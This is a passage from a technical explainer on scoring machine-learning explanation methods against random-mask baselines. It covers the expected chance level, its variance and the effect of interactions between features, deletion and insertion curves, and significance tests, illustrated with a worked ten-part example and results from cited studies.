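| Explanation | Relative fidelity |
|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.57 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.78 |
| MEGAN, one channel | 1.10 |
| MEGAN, one channel, supervised | 0.53 |

All four averages are above zero. The highest has a standard deviation of 3.03, nearly three times the average itself, so it isn't clear that it differs from zero. The lowest is for the supervised network, whose masks matched the true patterns almost perfectly.

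Networks trained on this dataset probably rely on the true patterns, so it is hard to defend the measure by arguing that those patterns are the wrong standard. Although the patterns determine the target, a network could rely on something else, and a mask showing the patterns would then be plausible without being faithful. But the graphs are random apart from the patterns, so a network has little else to predict from. When Teufel and Friederich retrained the original MEGAN on their version of the dataset, it explained about 97% of the variation in the target, which it could hardly have done while ignoring the patterns.

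Cancellation is a better explanation, and the random baseline makes its effect worse. When a red and a blue pattern cancel, removing everything in the correct mask does not change the prediction. A random mask of the same size usually includes more of one pattern than the other, so removing its contents does change the prediction. The correct explanation then scores below chance, as in the ten-part model, where the pair with 2 and −2 scores −1.6.

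The supervised and unsupervised versions of MEGAN are also different networks, and subtracting the random mean doesn't fully correct for that. If every possible mask changes one network's output twice as much as another's, its gap from the random mean is also twice as large, even when the explanations are identical. The figures don't distinguish this effect from cancellation, but they show that a higher relative fidelity doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate mask.

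### Scoring each direction separately

Putting the parts that raise the output and those that lower it in separate masks also changes the comparison with chance. The pair with 3 and −2 becomes two single-part masks, which change the output by 3 and 2. A random single part changes it by 1.1 on average, so the two masks score 1.9 and 0.9 above chance, whereas the combined mask scored 0.6 below.

The method in *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) splits a prediction into positive and negative contributions, which one could sort into two masks. The paper notes that many of the mask-based methods it was compared with give only non-negative scores, which can't be separated this way.

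Teufel and colleagues compute a score for two-channel MEGAN, called Fidelity\*, by suppressing one channel at a time. Fidelity\* has no random reference, so these scores aren't comparable to the relative fidelities in the table.

A random reference would be easy to add by drawing masks that match the size of each channel. In the ten-part model, the explanation with 3 and −2 and the one with 3 and 2 both have a Fidelity\* of 2.5. For the first, random masks with one part in each channel average zero, because every part is equally likely to land in either channel and counts with opposite signs in the two. The gap between the explanation and the random average is therefore 2.5. The second explanation has both parts in the positive channel, and its random masks average 0.3, so the gap is 2.2. This average is above zero because the ten parts raise the output on balance, so removing two at random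 tends to lower it.

Teufel and Friederich's RbMotifs results suggest that removing channels separately recovers what a network relies on. They measured how far the prediction moved when they left out one channel, and averaged this over graphs with similar explanations. The result for the blue triangle was −1.1, against a true contribution of −1. The results for the blue star (−2) and for graphs with both patterns (−3) matched the true contributions. With a single mask, a relative fidelity of 0.53 would not reveal these values.

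The same group has since used a simpler check. In *Generating Graphs for a Reason*, Teufel, Binz and Friederich (2026) measure how often each channel moves the prediction in the intended direction. They call this share the fidelity sign, and a model passes if the share is above 0.5. The two channels scored 0.73 and 0.74 on coloured graphs, and 0.99 and 0.96 on a calculated measure of how readily molecules dissolve in oil rather than water.

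The score expected by chance can differ from the 0.5 threshold. In the ten-part model, five parts raise the output, three lower it and two do nothing, so a random part would pass as positive evidence 50% of the time and as negative evidence 30% of the time. In a classifier for whether molecules cause mutations, the channel for harmless molecules scored 0.34 and failed. The researchers attribute this to harmless molecules having no distinctive structure whose removal would change the prediction. Scoring random masks of the same size would show whether 0.34 is worse than chance for that channel or about equal to it.

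*From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) combines attention to direction with a measured random baseline. The model it studies is a classifier that uses brain recordings to distinguish left from right movements, real or imagined. It outputs a single unbounded number whose sign gives the decision, so the scoring problem is much the same as in regression. For positive outputs, the researchers first removed the recording channels with the most positive relevance, and for negative outputs, those with the most negative. They also reversed the sign of the score for negative outputs so that positive and negative cases wouldn't cancel in the average.

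Over ten removal steps, layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces an output back through the network, scored 0.804. Removing channels in random order scored 0.052, a gap of about 0.75. The researchers report ratios to the random score rather than gaps, and here the ratio is 15.5. Ratios can make a weak method look strong when the random score is this close to zero. For example, a single gradient-based ranking applied to every recording scored 1.86 times as high as random, but the gap was only 0.044.

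## What a random mask should be expected to score

In an additive model, the average signed score of random masks can be calculated from two model runs, one on the full input and one with every part replaced. The average absolute score is harder to calculate, and interactions between parts complicate both calculations.

### The average signed change

A random mask of k parts out of n includes any particular part with probability k/n. If that part contributes $c_i$ to an additive model's output, it adds $c_i$ to the signed Fidelity+ when the mask includes it and nothing otherwise. On average it therefore adds $(k/n)c_i$. Summing over all the parts gives

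$$E[\text{Fidelity}^{+}(r)] = \frac{k}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i = \frac{k}{n}\,\bigl(f(x) - f(x_{\setminus \text{all}})\bigr).$$

The bracket is the total change in output when every part is replaced. In the ten-part model this is 3, so a random pair should score two-tenths of 3, or 0.6. This matches the average over all 45 pairs.

The same reasoning applies to soft masks with shuffled weights, as long as a weight of 0.9 removes 90% of a part's contribution. The average weight then replaces k/n. The earlier soft mask has an average weight of 0.15, so its chance score is 0.15 × 3 = 0.45.

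Single random masks can land far from the average. Let σ² be the variance of the ten contributions, which is 2.01. If a mask could include the same part twice, the variance of its score would be kσ², or 4.02 for a pair. Each part can appear only once, however, which reduces the variance slightly. For example, once a mask includes the part worth 3, the other nine parts add up to 0, so its second part averages 0 instead of 0.3. The University of British Columbia's lecture *Sampling from Finite Populations* gives the general rule that any two draws have a covariance of −σ²/(n − 1). A sum of k draws contains k(k − 1) of these covariance terms, so

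$$\text{Var}[\text{Fidelity}^{+}(r)] = k\sigma^2 - \frac{k(k-1)\sigma^2}{n-1} = k\sigma^2\,\frac{n-k}{n-1}.$$

For a pair, the variance is 3.57, so the standard deviation is about 1.89, more than three times the mean of 0.6.

| Parts removed | Mean signed change | Standard deviation | Mean absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.42 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.89 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.36 | 2.3 |
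| 8 | 2.4 | 1.89 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |

The spread is widest when a mask removes five of the ten parts. It is the same whether the mask removes two parts or eight, because choosing eight parts to remove is the same as choosing two to keep. Only one mask removes all ten parts, so the spread in that case is zero.

### Why absolute changes don't average to zero

Suppose a model has only two parts, which contribute 1 and −1 to its output, and a random mask removes one of them. The signed change is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the changes cancel and average zero. The absolute change is 1 every time, so it averages 1.

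The ten-part model behaves similarly. Subtracting 0.3 from every contribution would bring both the total and the signed average for random pairs to zero. The standard deviation would stay at 1.89, and the average absolute change would fall only from 1.6 to 1.53. When signed changes average zero and roughly follow a bell curve, the average absolute change is about 0.8 standard deviations, which here gives 1.51.

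The absolute average therefore depends on how much the contributions differ from each other, which can't be determined from the total change. A model with ten parts worth 0.3 each also has a total change of 3, but removing any two of its parts changes the output by exactly 0.6. Both models have a chance level of 0.6 for signed changes, but for absolute changes it is 0.6 for this model and 1.6 for the earlier one.

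One can still estimate the average absolute score for an additive model by removing each part separately to find its contribution. Treating the scores of random pairs as a bell curve with mean 0.6 and standard deviation 1.89 gives an estimate of 1.58, close to the exact 1.6. But this method requires a model run for every part. For a molecule with 30 atoms, it would be about as easy to run 30 random masks, which also work for models that aren't additive.

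### Interactions between parts

Parts interact when the effect of removing them together differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. For a pair, the size of the interaction is the joint effect minus that sum.

Suppose the ten-part model now adds 4 to its output as long as at least one of the two parts that were worth 0 is present. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 4, so the interaction is 4. The full prediction and the total change are now both 7.

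This interaction affects a random mask's score only if the mask includes both backups. The probability of including the first is k/n. Given that, k − 1 places remain for the other n − 1 parts, so the probability of including both is

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For two parts out of ten, this is 1/45. The backups therefore add 4/45, or about 0.09, to the average signed score of a random pair, raising it from 0.6 to 0.69. Taking two-tenths of the total change would give 1.4, about twice the correct figure.

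Suppose instead that the model adds 4 only when both parts are present. Removing either one lowers the output by 4, and removing both also lowers it by 4, so the interaction is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. Of the 45 possible pairs, 17 include at least one of the two parts, so the average score for a random pair rises to 0.6 + 4 × 17/45 = 2.11.

| Parts removed | k/n of the total change | True average: backups | True average: both required |
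|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 0.69 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.39 | 4.61 |
| 8 | 5.6 | 4.89 | 6.31 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

When several input features carry the same information, random masking does little harm to a model's predictions until much of the input is gone. Masking just a few features at random does disproportionate harm if the model relies on features in combination.

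Larger groups of parts can interact too. If $w_u$ is the interaction of a group $u$ with $|u|$ members, with $w_u$ for a single part being the change from removing it alone, the general formula is

$$E[\text{Fidelity}^{+}(r)] = \sum_{u} w_u\,\frac{k(k-1)\cdots(k-|u|+1)}{n(n-1)\cdots(n-|u|+1)}.$$

This is exact for any model, but it has a term for every possible group of parts, so ten parts give over a thousand terms and 30 give over a billion. It helps explain why chance levels differ but is rarely useful for computing one.

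### The straight line as a reference

In *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) adapted the deletion and insertion curves of Petsiuk and colleagues and built a chance level into the score.

The deletion test uses two data points, the one to be explained and a reference. It replaces the features of the first point with those of the reference, one at a time, starting with the feature that the explanation ranks as raising the output most. The outputs form a curve from the prediction for the first point to the prediction for the reference, and the score is how far this curve falls below a straight line between its ends. The insertion test starts at the reference and restores the original features in the same order, and its score is how far the curve rises above the line. Larger scores are better in both tests.

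An ordinary area under the curve would depend on where the output's zero is, so adding 10 to every prediction would enlarge it without changing the explanation. The area between the curve and the line would stay the same, because both would move up by 10.

In an additive model, the straight line is also the average curve for random orders, because removing k of the n features at random changes the output by k/n of the total change on average. The expected area between a random order's curve and the line is therefore zero. For any order, the distance between the curve and the line at each step is the signed gap over chance for that mask size, and the area averages this gap over all sizes.

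In the original ten-part model, removing the parts from the largest contribution to the smallest gives outputs that average −2.09 over the 11 points of the curve. The straight line from 3 to 0 averages 1.5, so the area between it and the curve is 3.59, the best possible score. The insertion area is also 3.59. Scores for single random orders are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.23.

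Interactions bend the average random curve away from the line. Imagine shuffling the parts and then inserting a marker at a random position among them, with everything before the marker removed. This is equivalent to averaging over every mask size from 0 to n. The members of a group are all removed if the marker comes after every one of them, and since the marker and the members are equally likely to be in any order, this has a probability of 1/(|u| + 1). It is one-half for a single part, one-third for a pair and one-quarter for three parts. The straight line in effect counts every group at one-half, so with the area taken as an average over the curve's n + 1 points, a random order is expected to score

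$$E[\text{deletion area}] = \sum_{u} w_u\left(\frac{1}{|u|+1} - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Single parts contribute nothing to the expected deletion area, and each pair contributes minus one-sixth of its interaction. The expected area is therefore −0.67 for the model with backups, whose interaction is 4, and 0.67 for the model that needs both parts. An explanation with a deletion area of 0.5 would score above chance in the first model and below chance in the second.

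Interactions also affect which order is best. Hama and colleagues show that ranking features by Shapley value doesn't always produce the largest area. A feature's Shapley value is its effect averaged over all the orders in which features could be added. Ranking by it does produce the largest area for additive models and for steadily rising or falling functions of them, such as logistic regression. In the model that needs both parts, each of the two has a Shapley value of 2, so the ranking places them side by side near the top. Removing the first lowers the output by 4, but removing the second has no further effect. A better deletion order would remove one of them first and the other only after all the other parts that raise the output.

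### Why the two areas cancel

For random orders, the expected insertion and deletion areas add up to zero whether or not the features interact. Deleting three random features out of ten gives a mixture of seven original values and three replacement values, as does inserting seven random features into the reference. The average deletion curve is therefore the average insertion curve in reverse, and both have the same average distance from the line. Distance below the line counts as positive in the deletion test and negative in the insertion test, so the two expected areas cancel.

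This requires the same replacement values in the deletion and insertion tests. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, point out that image researchers typically use different values, setting deleted pixels to zero but starting insertion from a blurred image. Random orders then produce two different sets of mixtures, so the areas for the two tests need not cancel.

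*XpertAI* (2024), a study of explanations for regression models, adopts the area score and describes the straight line as corresponding to "random sorting", which is only approximately true for its neural networks. But the study removes features in both descending and ascending order and adds the two areas, because the two curves can be asymmetrical. Removing the lowest-ranked features first produces the same mixtures as insertion, so with signed areas the expected sum for random orders is zero, even when features interact.

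*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Bluecher et al., 2024) combines removing the most influential features first with removing the least influential first, but for a different reason. With only one of these orders, the ranking of explanation methods depended on how the removed pixels were replaced. The combined score ranked the methods consistently across 40 replacement strategies. This is plausibly because a replacement strategy that does unusual damage to an image does it in both orders, so much of the effect on the combined score cancels.

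### House prices in Bangalore

Hama and colleagues first tested explanations of a neural network that predicts house prices in Bangalore from 38 features, most of them yes-or-no. They scored the explanations on 391 held-out houses, in units of 10 million rupees. To choose a reference for each house, they took the 20 most similar houses that differed from it in at least 12 features, then picked the one whose predicted price differed most. Using similar houses makes the mixtures more realistic, and a large difference in predicted price gives the explanation something to account for.

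They compared LIME with five other methods:

- Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from many mixtures of the two houses.
- Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a straight path from the reference to the house.
- DeepLIFT traces the difference between the two predictions back through the network.
- Vanilla gradient uses only the output's sensitivity to each feature at the house itself.
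- Input×gradient multiplies that sensitivity by the feature's value.

| Ranking | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 0.425 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 0.395 |
| Input×gradient | 0.206 | 0.185 |
| Vanilla gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 |
| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 |

Kernel SHAP's insertion curve averaged about 6.3 million rupees above the line. Integrated gradients came close with much less computation, using 500 points along its path compared with Kernel SHAP's 120,000 samples. On deletion, the two were practically tied with DeepLIFT.

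The random orders scored about zero on both tests, with standard errors of 0.023 and 0.012. The line therefore approximated chance performance well here, even though a neural network is unlikely to be additive. Vanilla gradient did worse than random on both tests, though only by about two standard errors.

The score favours methods that use the reference house. Vanilla gradient and input×gradient don't use it, so they can't account for which features will change or by how much. Hama and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They also note that vanilla gradient depends on how the features are scaled, and that neither scale they considered was specific to the two houses being compared.

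### Electron collisions at CERN

The second dataset contains collisions recorded at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each record describes two electrons (or their antiparticles, positrons), with 16 features for their energies, momenta, directions and charges. The network predicts the pair's invariant mass, which depends on both energy and momentum and ranges from 2 to 110 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) in this data.

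Hama and colleagues scored 2,000 held-out collisions with three kinds of reference. The first was a similar collision with a very different prediction, chosen much as it was for the houses, except that all 16 features had to differ. The second was another collision picked at random. The third was an artificial point with every feature set to its average.

| Reference and test | Random order | Vanilla gradient | Kernel SHAP |
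|---|---|---|---|
| Similar collision, insertion | −0.380 | −1.310 | 18.535 |
| Similar collision, deletion | −0.268 | 0.226 | 16.752 |
| Random collision, insertion | 3.795 | 1.707 | 30.392 |
| Random collision, deletion | −3.797 | −5.571 | 11.806 |
| Average values, insertion | 4.242 | 4.803 | 23.518 |
| Average values, deletion | −4.323 | −4.025 | 7.621 |

Random orders again scored close to zero with similar collisions, but with random partners they scored 3.795 on insertion and −3.797 on deletion. These two scores add up to almost zero, as the theory predicts.

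This changes how to interpret the other scores. Vanilla gradient's insertion area of 1.707 was 2.1 GeV worse than a random order's. But the area is positive, so its curve was above the line, and anyone treating the line as chance would wrongly conclude that the method had done better than chance. Kernel SHAP's 30.392 was 26.6 GeV better than random, so the choice of reference level hardly affects the conclusion about it.

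A raw score can also make an explanation look worse than it is. LIME's deletion area was only 1.420 with average values as the reference, which looks close to useless. Random orders scored −4.323 on the same test, so LIME beat chance by 5.7 GeV. Subtracting the chance score also narrows the difference between Kernel SHAP's two scores with random partners. The raw areas are 30.4 and 11.8, and the gaps over chance are 26.6 and 15.6.

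Adding the two areas correctly shows that vanilla gradient scores below chance, without using any random orders. With random partners, its sum is −3.86, clearly below the zero expected by chance, while Kernel SHAP's sum is 42.2.

### Why random collisions raised the prediction

An insertion area of 3.8 for random orders means that predictions for mixtures of two collisions averaged 3.8 GeV above the line. Hama and colleagues attribute the general imbalance between the tests to the shape of the output. Invariant mass can't be negative, and the network never predicted a negative value, so replacing features could raise a prediction a lot but could not lower it below zero.

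The square of the invariant mass is approximately the square of the total energy minus the square of the total momentum, in suitable units. Take one collision with energy 50 and momentum 40, which has a mass of 30, and another with energy 13 and momentum 12, which has a mass of 5. Combining the first energy with the second momentum gives a mass of 48.5. The opposite combination gives a negative square, which is physically impossible, but the network still makes a prediction, and its predictions are never below zero. The two mixtures therefore average at least 24, while the midpoint of the line is 17.5.

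The real network behaved more extremely than this. For one random pair, the insertion area exceeded 150 GeV, although no collision in the dataset has a mass above 110 GeV. The network was responding to a combination of values unlike any in its training data. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both correctly identified the features responsible, so the large area was real evidence of how the network treats impossible collisions.

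The correlation between the insertion and deletion areas is another sign of interactions. In an additive model, the two areas are equal for any given order of features, so they would be perfectly correlated across data points. For Kernel SHAP, the correlation was 0.82 with similar collisions, 0.59 with average values and −0.28 with random partners. Random partners probably produced the strongest interactions because the paired points were often far apart, which made the mixtures less realistic. This would also explain why random orders scored so close to zero with similar collisions and similar houses.

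*Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, avoids impossible mixtures. It averages the predictions for real collisions that resemble the target on the features kept so far, instead of replacing a feature's value. Random orders scored −0.461 on insertion and 0.406 on deletion, each more than three standard errors from zero, and the two scores sum to −0.055. Using only real data made the problem much smaller but did not remove it, because averages over groups of real collisions can also involve interactions.

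The follow-up also tested a ranking based only on how strongly each feature distinguishes a collision from the others. It scored 1.24 on insertion and 3.12 on deletion, or 1.70 and 2.71 relative to random orders, so it did better than chance without using the network's predictions. Features on which a collision is unusual also tend to influence its prediction.

### When random masks have to be run

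For signed changes in a model known to be additive, the k/n formula is better than sampling. It gives the chance level for every mask size from two runs per input, whereas sampling takes ten or a hundred runs for each size. The formula also has no sampling error, while in the ten-part model the mean signed change from ten random pairs has a standard error of 0.6, as large as the true mean.

Some models are additive only at a certain level. The network of Musiał and colleagues adds up contributions from molecular fragments, so the formula would suit masks made of whole fragments if removing one fragment doesn't change the contributions of the others. The formula might not suit masks of single atoms, since atoms can interact within a fragment.

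A quick check for other models is to remove each part separately and compare the sum of the changes with the change from removing them all at once. In the ten-part model, removing everything changes the output by 7, but the separate changes add up to 3 in the version with backups and 11 in the version where both parts are required. A mismatch proves that parts interact, but a match is weaker evidence that they don't, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

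Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, define a broader measure, the additive share of a model. They average the model's predictions at each value of a feature to get a curve for that feature, then add the curves up to form an additive approximation, $f_{\text{add}}$. The share is

$$R^2_{\text{add}} = 1 - \frac{E[(f(X) - f_{\text{add}}(X))^2]}{\text{Var}(f(X))}.$$

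A share of 1 means the model is fully additive on the data. When the features are independent, no additive formula can do better than this approximation, and the rest of the variance comes from interactions. When features are related, this limit no longer holds, and the share can even be negative. On 13 real datasets, 48% of the results for additive predictors built from other explanation methods exceeded the approximation's share. The CERN data would be a poor case for this measure, since only eight of its 16 features are independent and the rest are calculated from them.

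Even a high share wouldn't guarantee that the formula works for a removal test. The share describes the model's behaviour on real inputs, while random masks create inputs with parts missing, and a model that is almost additive on real molecules may not be on half-blank ones. A high share is a reason to try the formula, and a small batch of random masks would then show whether it holds.

The formula also depends on how the random masks are drawn. If every mask must contain four of a molecule's 12 atoms and two of its 13 bonds, the shares for atoms and bonds have to be calculated separately. If the masks must be connected groups of atoms, atoms in the middle of the molecule appear more often than atoms at the ends, so k/n is wrong for both.

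Absolute changes and models with unknown interactions generally require real random masks. For image classifiers, a straight-line estimate could be far off. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) found that masking random pixels made a classifier's score fall faster at first than masking the pixels that explanations ranked highest. Scattered pixels carry little of the evidence in a picture, but blanking them creates an image unlike any in the training data. As in the version of the ten-part example that needs both parts, a few random removals lower the output by much more than their share.

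Testing only some mask sizes reduces the computation needed for long curves. Møller and colleagues bound the resulting error, using the same correction for drawing without replacement as the variance formula above. For a curve of 1,000 points with a standard deviation of 1, testing 100 points at random gives at most about a 7% chance of misjudging the curve's average height by more than 0.5. This bound covers a single order of features, so a random baseline still has to average over many random orders, each of which can use its own selection of sizes.

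## Testing whether the gap over chance is statistically significant

In the ten-part model, 17 of the 45 possible pairs score above the random average of 1.6. A random choice of parts would therefore often produce a positive gap, so a positive gap alone is weak evidence. A significance test measures how likely a random choice is to produce a gap at least as large as the one observed.

Researchers need one test to check whether a single explanation beats chance on its input, and another to check whether an explanation method beats chance on average over many inputs. A method can beat chance on average but fail to do so on a sizable share of inputs.

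### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis of a test is the assumption that the result is due to chance. For one explanation, it is that the explanation's k parts were drawn at random from the n parts of the input, with every set of k equally likely. Only the choice of parts is random, because the model, the input and the replacement rule stay fixed. The p-value is the probability that such a draw would score at least as well as the explanation. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

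The result depends on how the random masks are drawn. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested four published circuits, the parts of a network thought to carry out a task. They removed each circuit and compared the damage with that from removing random circuits of the same size. All four published circuits did significantly more damage than random circuits drawn only from outside the published one, but only three did when the random circuits came from the whole network. Drawing only from outside the explanation also makes the test easier to pass in the ten-part model, because it lowers the random mean.

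Draws can also favour some parts over others. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) measured the overlap between the top-ranked connections in two versions of a model. The overlap was 0.142, compared with an average of 0.117 for uniform draws of the same size (p = 0.100). When the draws were weighted towards high-scoring connections, their average rose to 0.137 and the p-value to 0.387. A p-value is therefore hard to interpret unless researchers say which kind of draw they used.

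### Testing a single explanation

If you can run every mask of the same size as the explanation, the p-value is the share of those masks, including the explanation itself, that do at least as well as the explanation.

| Named parts | Absolute change | Pairs that do at least as well | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 1 of 45 | 0.02 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 2 of 45 | 0.04 |
| −1.5 and −2 | 3.5 | 5 of 45 | 0.11 |
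| 3 and 0 | 3 | 8 of 45 | 0.18 |
| 3 and −2 | 1 | 32 of 45 | 0.71 |

Only the top two pairs are significant at the 5% level. The pair with −1.5 and −2 isn't significant, even though it scores 1.9 above chance. An explanation consisting of one part out of ten can't have a p-value below 0.1, even if that part is the most influential. With inputs this small, testing the method over many inputs makes more sense.

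Larger inputs have too many masks to run, so one draws M random masks and counts the number, b, that do at least as well as the explanation. The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{b+1}{M+1}.$$

Under the null hypothesis, the explanation is one more random draw, so it is equally likely to take any of the M + 1 places in the ranking. The probability that it lands in the top b + 1 places is the fraction above. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula and shows that it amounts to counting the observed case as one of the draws.

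Many researchers use b/M instead, which *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) criticises in the context of genetics. With ten random masks, b/M is zero whenever the explanation scores better than all of them. A random choice of parts would do so one time in 11, so a test at the 5% level would produce false positives about 9% of the time.

The formula with the added ones gives a slightly high p-value when there are few possible masks, because some random draws will repeat the explanation's own mask and count against it. Phipson and Smyth give exact values for a case with 252 possible arrangements, the number of ways to choose five parts out of ten. If none of 100 random draws does as well as the explanation, the exact p-value is 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. The difference is negligible for a molecule with millions of possible masks.

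The number of random masks limits how small the p-value can be. It also affects how often a good explanation passes, as the best pair in the ten-part model shows:

| Random masks | Smallest possible p-value | Chance that the best pair is significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.091 | 0% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 65% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 93% |
| 999 | 0.001 | nearly 100% |

Teufel and colleagues drew ten random masks per explanation, which is enough to estimate a mean but too few to produce a significant result for a single explanation. Phipson and Smyth point out that the test is still valid with few draws, but more likely to miss real effects.

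### Why the ranking is safer than a bell curve

A common shortcut is to calculate how many standard deviations the explanation's score is above the random mean, then convert that to a p-value using a normal distribution. The p-value can be badly wrong when the random scores are skewed. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. The researchers selected six of its 16 attention heads, the components that combine information from different particles, and switched off the rest. The network then scored 0.953 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

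They compared this with 200 random sets of six heads, which averaged 0.869 with a standard deviation of 0.125. The chosen set was only 0.67 standard deviations above the mean, which would give a p-value of about 0.25 if the scores followed a bell curve. But only eight random sets scored as high, so the p-value from the ranking is 9/201, or 0.045. The two p-values differ because several random sets scored above 0.93 while others fell below 0.65, and the low scores inflate the standard deviation, so the researchers reported the ranking.

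A p-value of 0.045 is still only just below the 0.05 threshold. A different 200 random sets could easily have included ten that did at least as well, which would have given 0.055. Running all 8,008 possible sets would replace the estimate with an exact rank.

One can also test whether an explanation beats a large share of random masks. Shi and colleagues tested whether each circuit was better than at least 90% of random circuits, using 100 draws and a 5% significance level, so a circuit had to beat at least 96 of the 100 to pass. Beating 96 of 100 also gives a p-value just under 0.05 by the ranking formula, but it is good evidence only that the circuit is in the top 10%. Showing that it is in the top 5% would take a better result or more draws.

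### Testing a method over many inputs

To test a method, one calculates the gap over chance for each input, then checks whether the average gap differs from zero. If the N gaps have mean $\bar{d}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{N}}.$$

The denominator is the standard error, which measures how far the average is likely to be from its true value. With 30 inputs, t has to be above about 2.05 or below about −2.05 to be significant at the 5% level. This is a two-sided test, so it allows for the method being better or worse than chance.

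This is called a paired test because it compares each explanation with random masks on the same input. Removing any set of columns can change the prediction by many more patients for a large clinical trial than for a small one. Treating the explanation scores and random scores as unrelated groups would let these differences between trials hide a small but consistent advantage. Taking the difference between the two scores within each trial removes much of that variation.

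A few extreme gaps can make the t-test unreliable. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is less sensitive to them because it ranks the gaps by absolute size and checks whether the ranks of the positive gaps add up to significantly more than those of the negative gaps. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) recommends it for comparing explanation methods with a random baseline. The study tested 14 methods on 256 images from each of eight datasets. On the smallest images, most methods beat random rankings on nearly every metric. On larger images, whether a method beat random rankings depended much more on the metric.

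They used one random ranking per image, which is valid because the randomness of individual draws averages out over the images. More random masks per input make the test more sensitive, but the benefit shrinks quickly. Suppose the true gaps vary between inputs with a standard deviation of 1, and random scores vary as much as they do for pairs in the ten-part model. The measured gaps then have a standard deviation of about 1.54 with one random mask per input, 1.07 with ten, and 1.01 with 99. Beyond ten masks per input, adding more inputs is usually a better use of computing time.

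### A test on sales forecasts

In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) applied a paired test to a neural regression model that predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90 days of sales and promotions. The model covers 174,685 series, each recording one product's sales in one store.

Kechyn drew 30 series at random, ranked the input positions in each by importance, and ran a deletion test and an insertion test. At each step, the deletion test measured how far the forecast had moved from the original, and the insertion test measured how far it still was from the original. The gap in each test is the difference between the curve for the explanation's order and the curve for random order. A positive gap means the explanation's order did better than random order.

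| | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 0.217 | 0.271 |
| Standard deviation between series | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| t | 4.95 | 3.29 |
| p-value | 0.00003 | 0.003 |
| Mean gap across five seeds | 0.216 to 0.263 | 0.269 to 0.284 |
| Largest p-value across five seeds | 0.0001 | 0.004 |

Both results are clearly significant, with 95% confidence intervals for the mean gap of roughly 0.13 to 0.31 for deletion and 0.10 to 0.44 for insertion. Because the series are a random sample, this is good evidence that the rankings beat random order on average across the whole collection.

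These results are much weaker evidence about any one series. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, about 18% of series would score below chance on deletion and about 27% on insertion. Kechyn acknowledges that individual series can differ substantially from the average. A retailer deciding how much of one product to stock would need a separate test for that series, with at least 19 random orderings.

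The paper doesn't state how many random orders Kechyn used, and its link to the code is a placeholder. With only one random order per series, much of the spread between series could come from chance rather than from differences in how good the explanations are. It also matters whether each series had its own random orders. If all 30 shared one order that happened to leave the most recent days until last, every gap could be too large, and the t-test would not detect the problem.

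The five seeds change only the background sample that SHAP uses to calculate importance. They show that the result doesn't depend on that sample, but not whether it would hold for other forecasting networks.

The role of the background sample also suggests that the test scored a SHAP ranking of individual positions. Kechyn's main proposal is a different method that doesn't need a background sample. It reveals groups of inputs, such as the recent trend and the promotions, in a fixed order and measures how the forecast changes. If the test did use the SHAP ranking, its p-values are not direct evidence for the main proposal.

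### Reading a published standard deviation

Papers often report a mean and a standard deviation without a test, but readers can do a rough check themselves if they know the number of repetitions. Teufel and colleagues reported a relative fidelity of 1.10 for single-channel MEGAN, with a standard deviation of 3.03 over 25 repetitions. The standard error is 3.03/√25, or about 0.61, so t is 1.10/0.61, or about 1.8. This is below the roughly 2.06 required for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test with 25 repetitions. The p-value is about 0.08, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.15 to 2.35.

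A one-sided test, which counts only results better than chance as evidence, would give a p-value of about 0.04. The test would be legitimate if the researchers had chosen it in advance. Choosing it after seeing that the average is positive doubles the false positive rate.

Teufel and colleagues print MEGAN's 1.10 in bold as the best result among the single-mask methods. GNNExplainer's 0.78 is far above zero, since its standard deviation of 0.20 gives a standard error of 0.04. The difference between the two methods is 0.32, about half of MEGAN's standard error, which is too small to justify ranking MEGAN above GNNExplainer on this measure.

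A standard deviation as large as MEGAN's can also indicate outliers. If 24 repetitions had scored 0.5 and one had scored 15.5, the mean would be 1.10 and the standard deviation 3.00, almost exactly the published figures. The individual scores, or just the median, would show whether something like this happened.

The conclusions a significance test supports depend on what was repeated. Kechyn's 30 gaps come from different series and one trained network, so they support conclusions about other series with that network. The 25 repetitions for MEGAN are complete runs of the experiment, so they show how much the average varies from run to run.

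### Repeated masks are not new inputs

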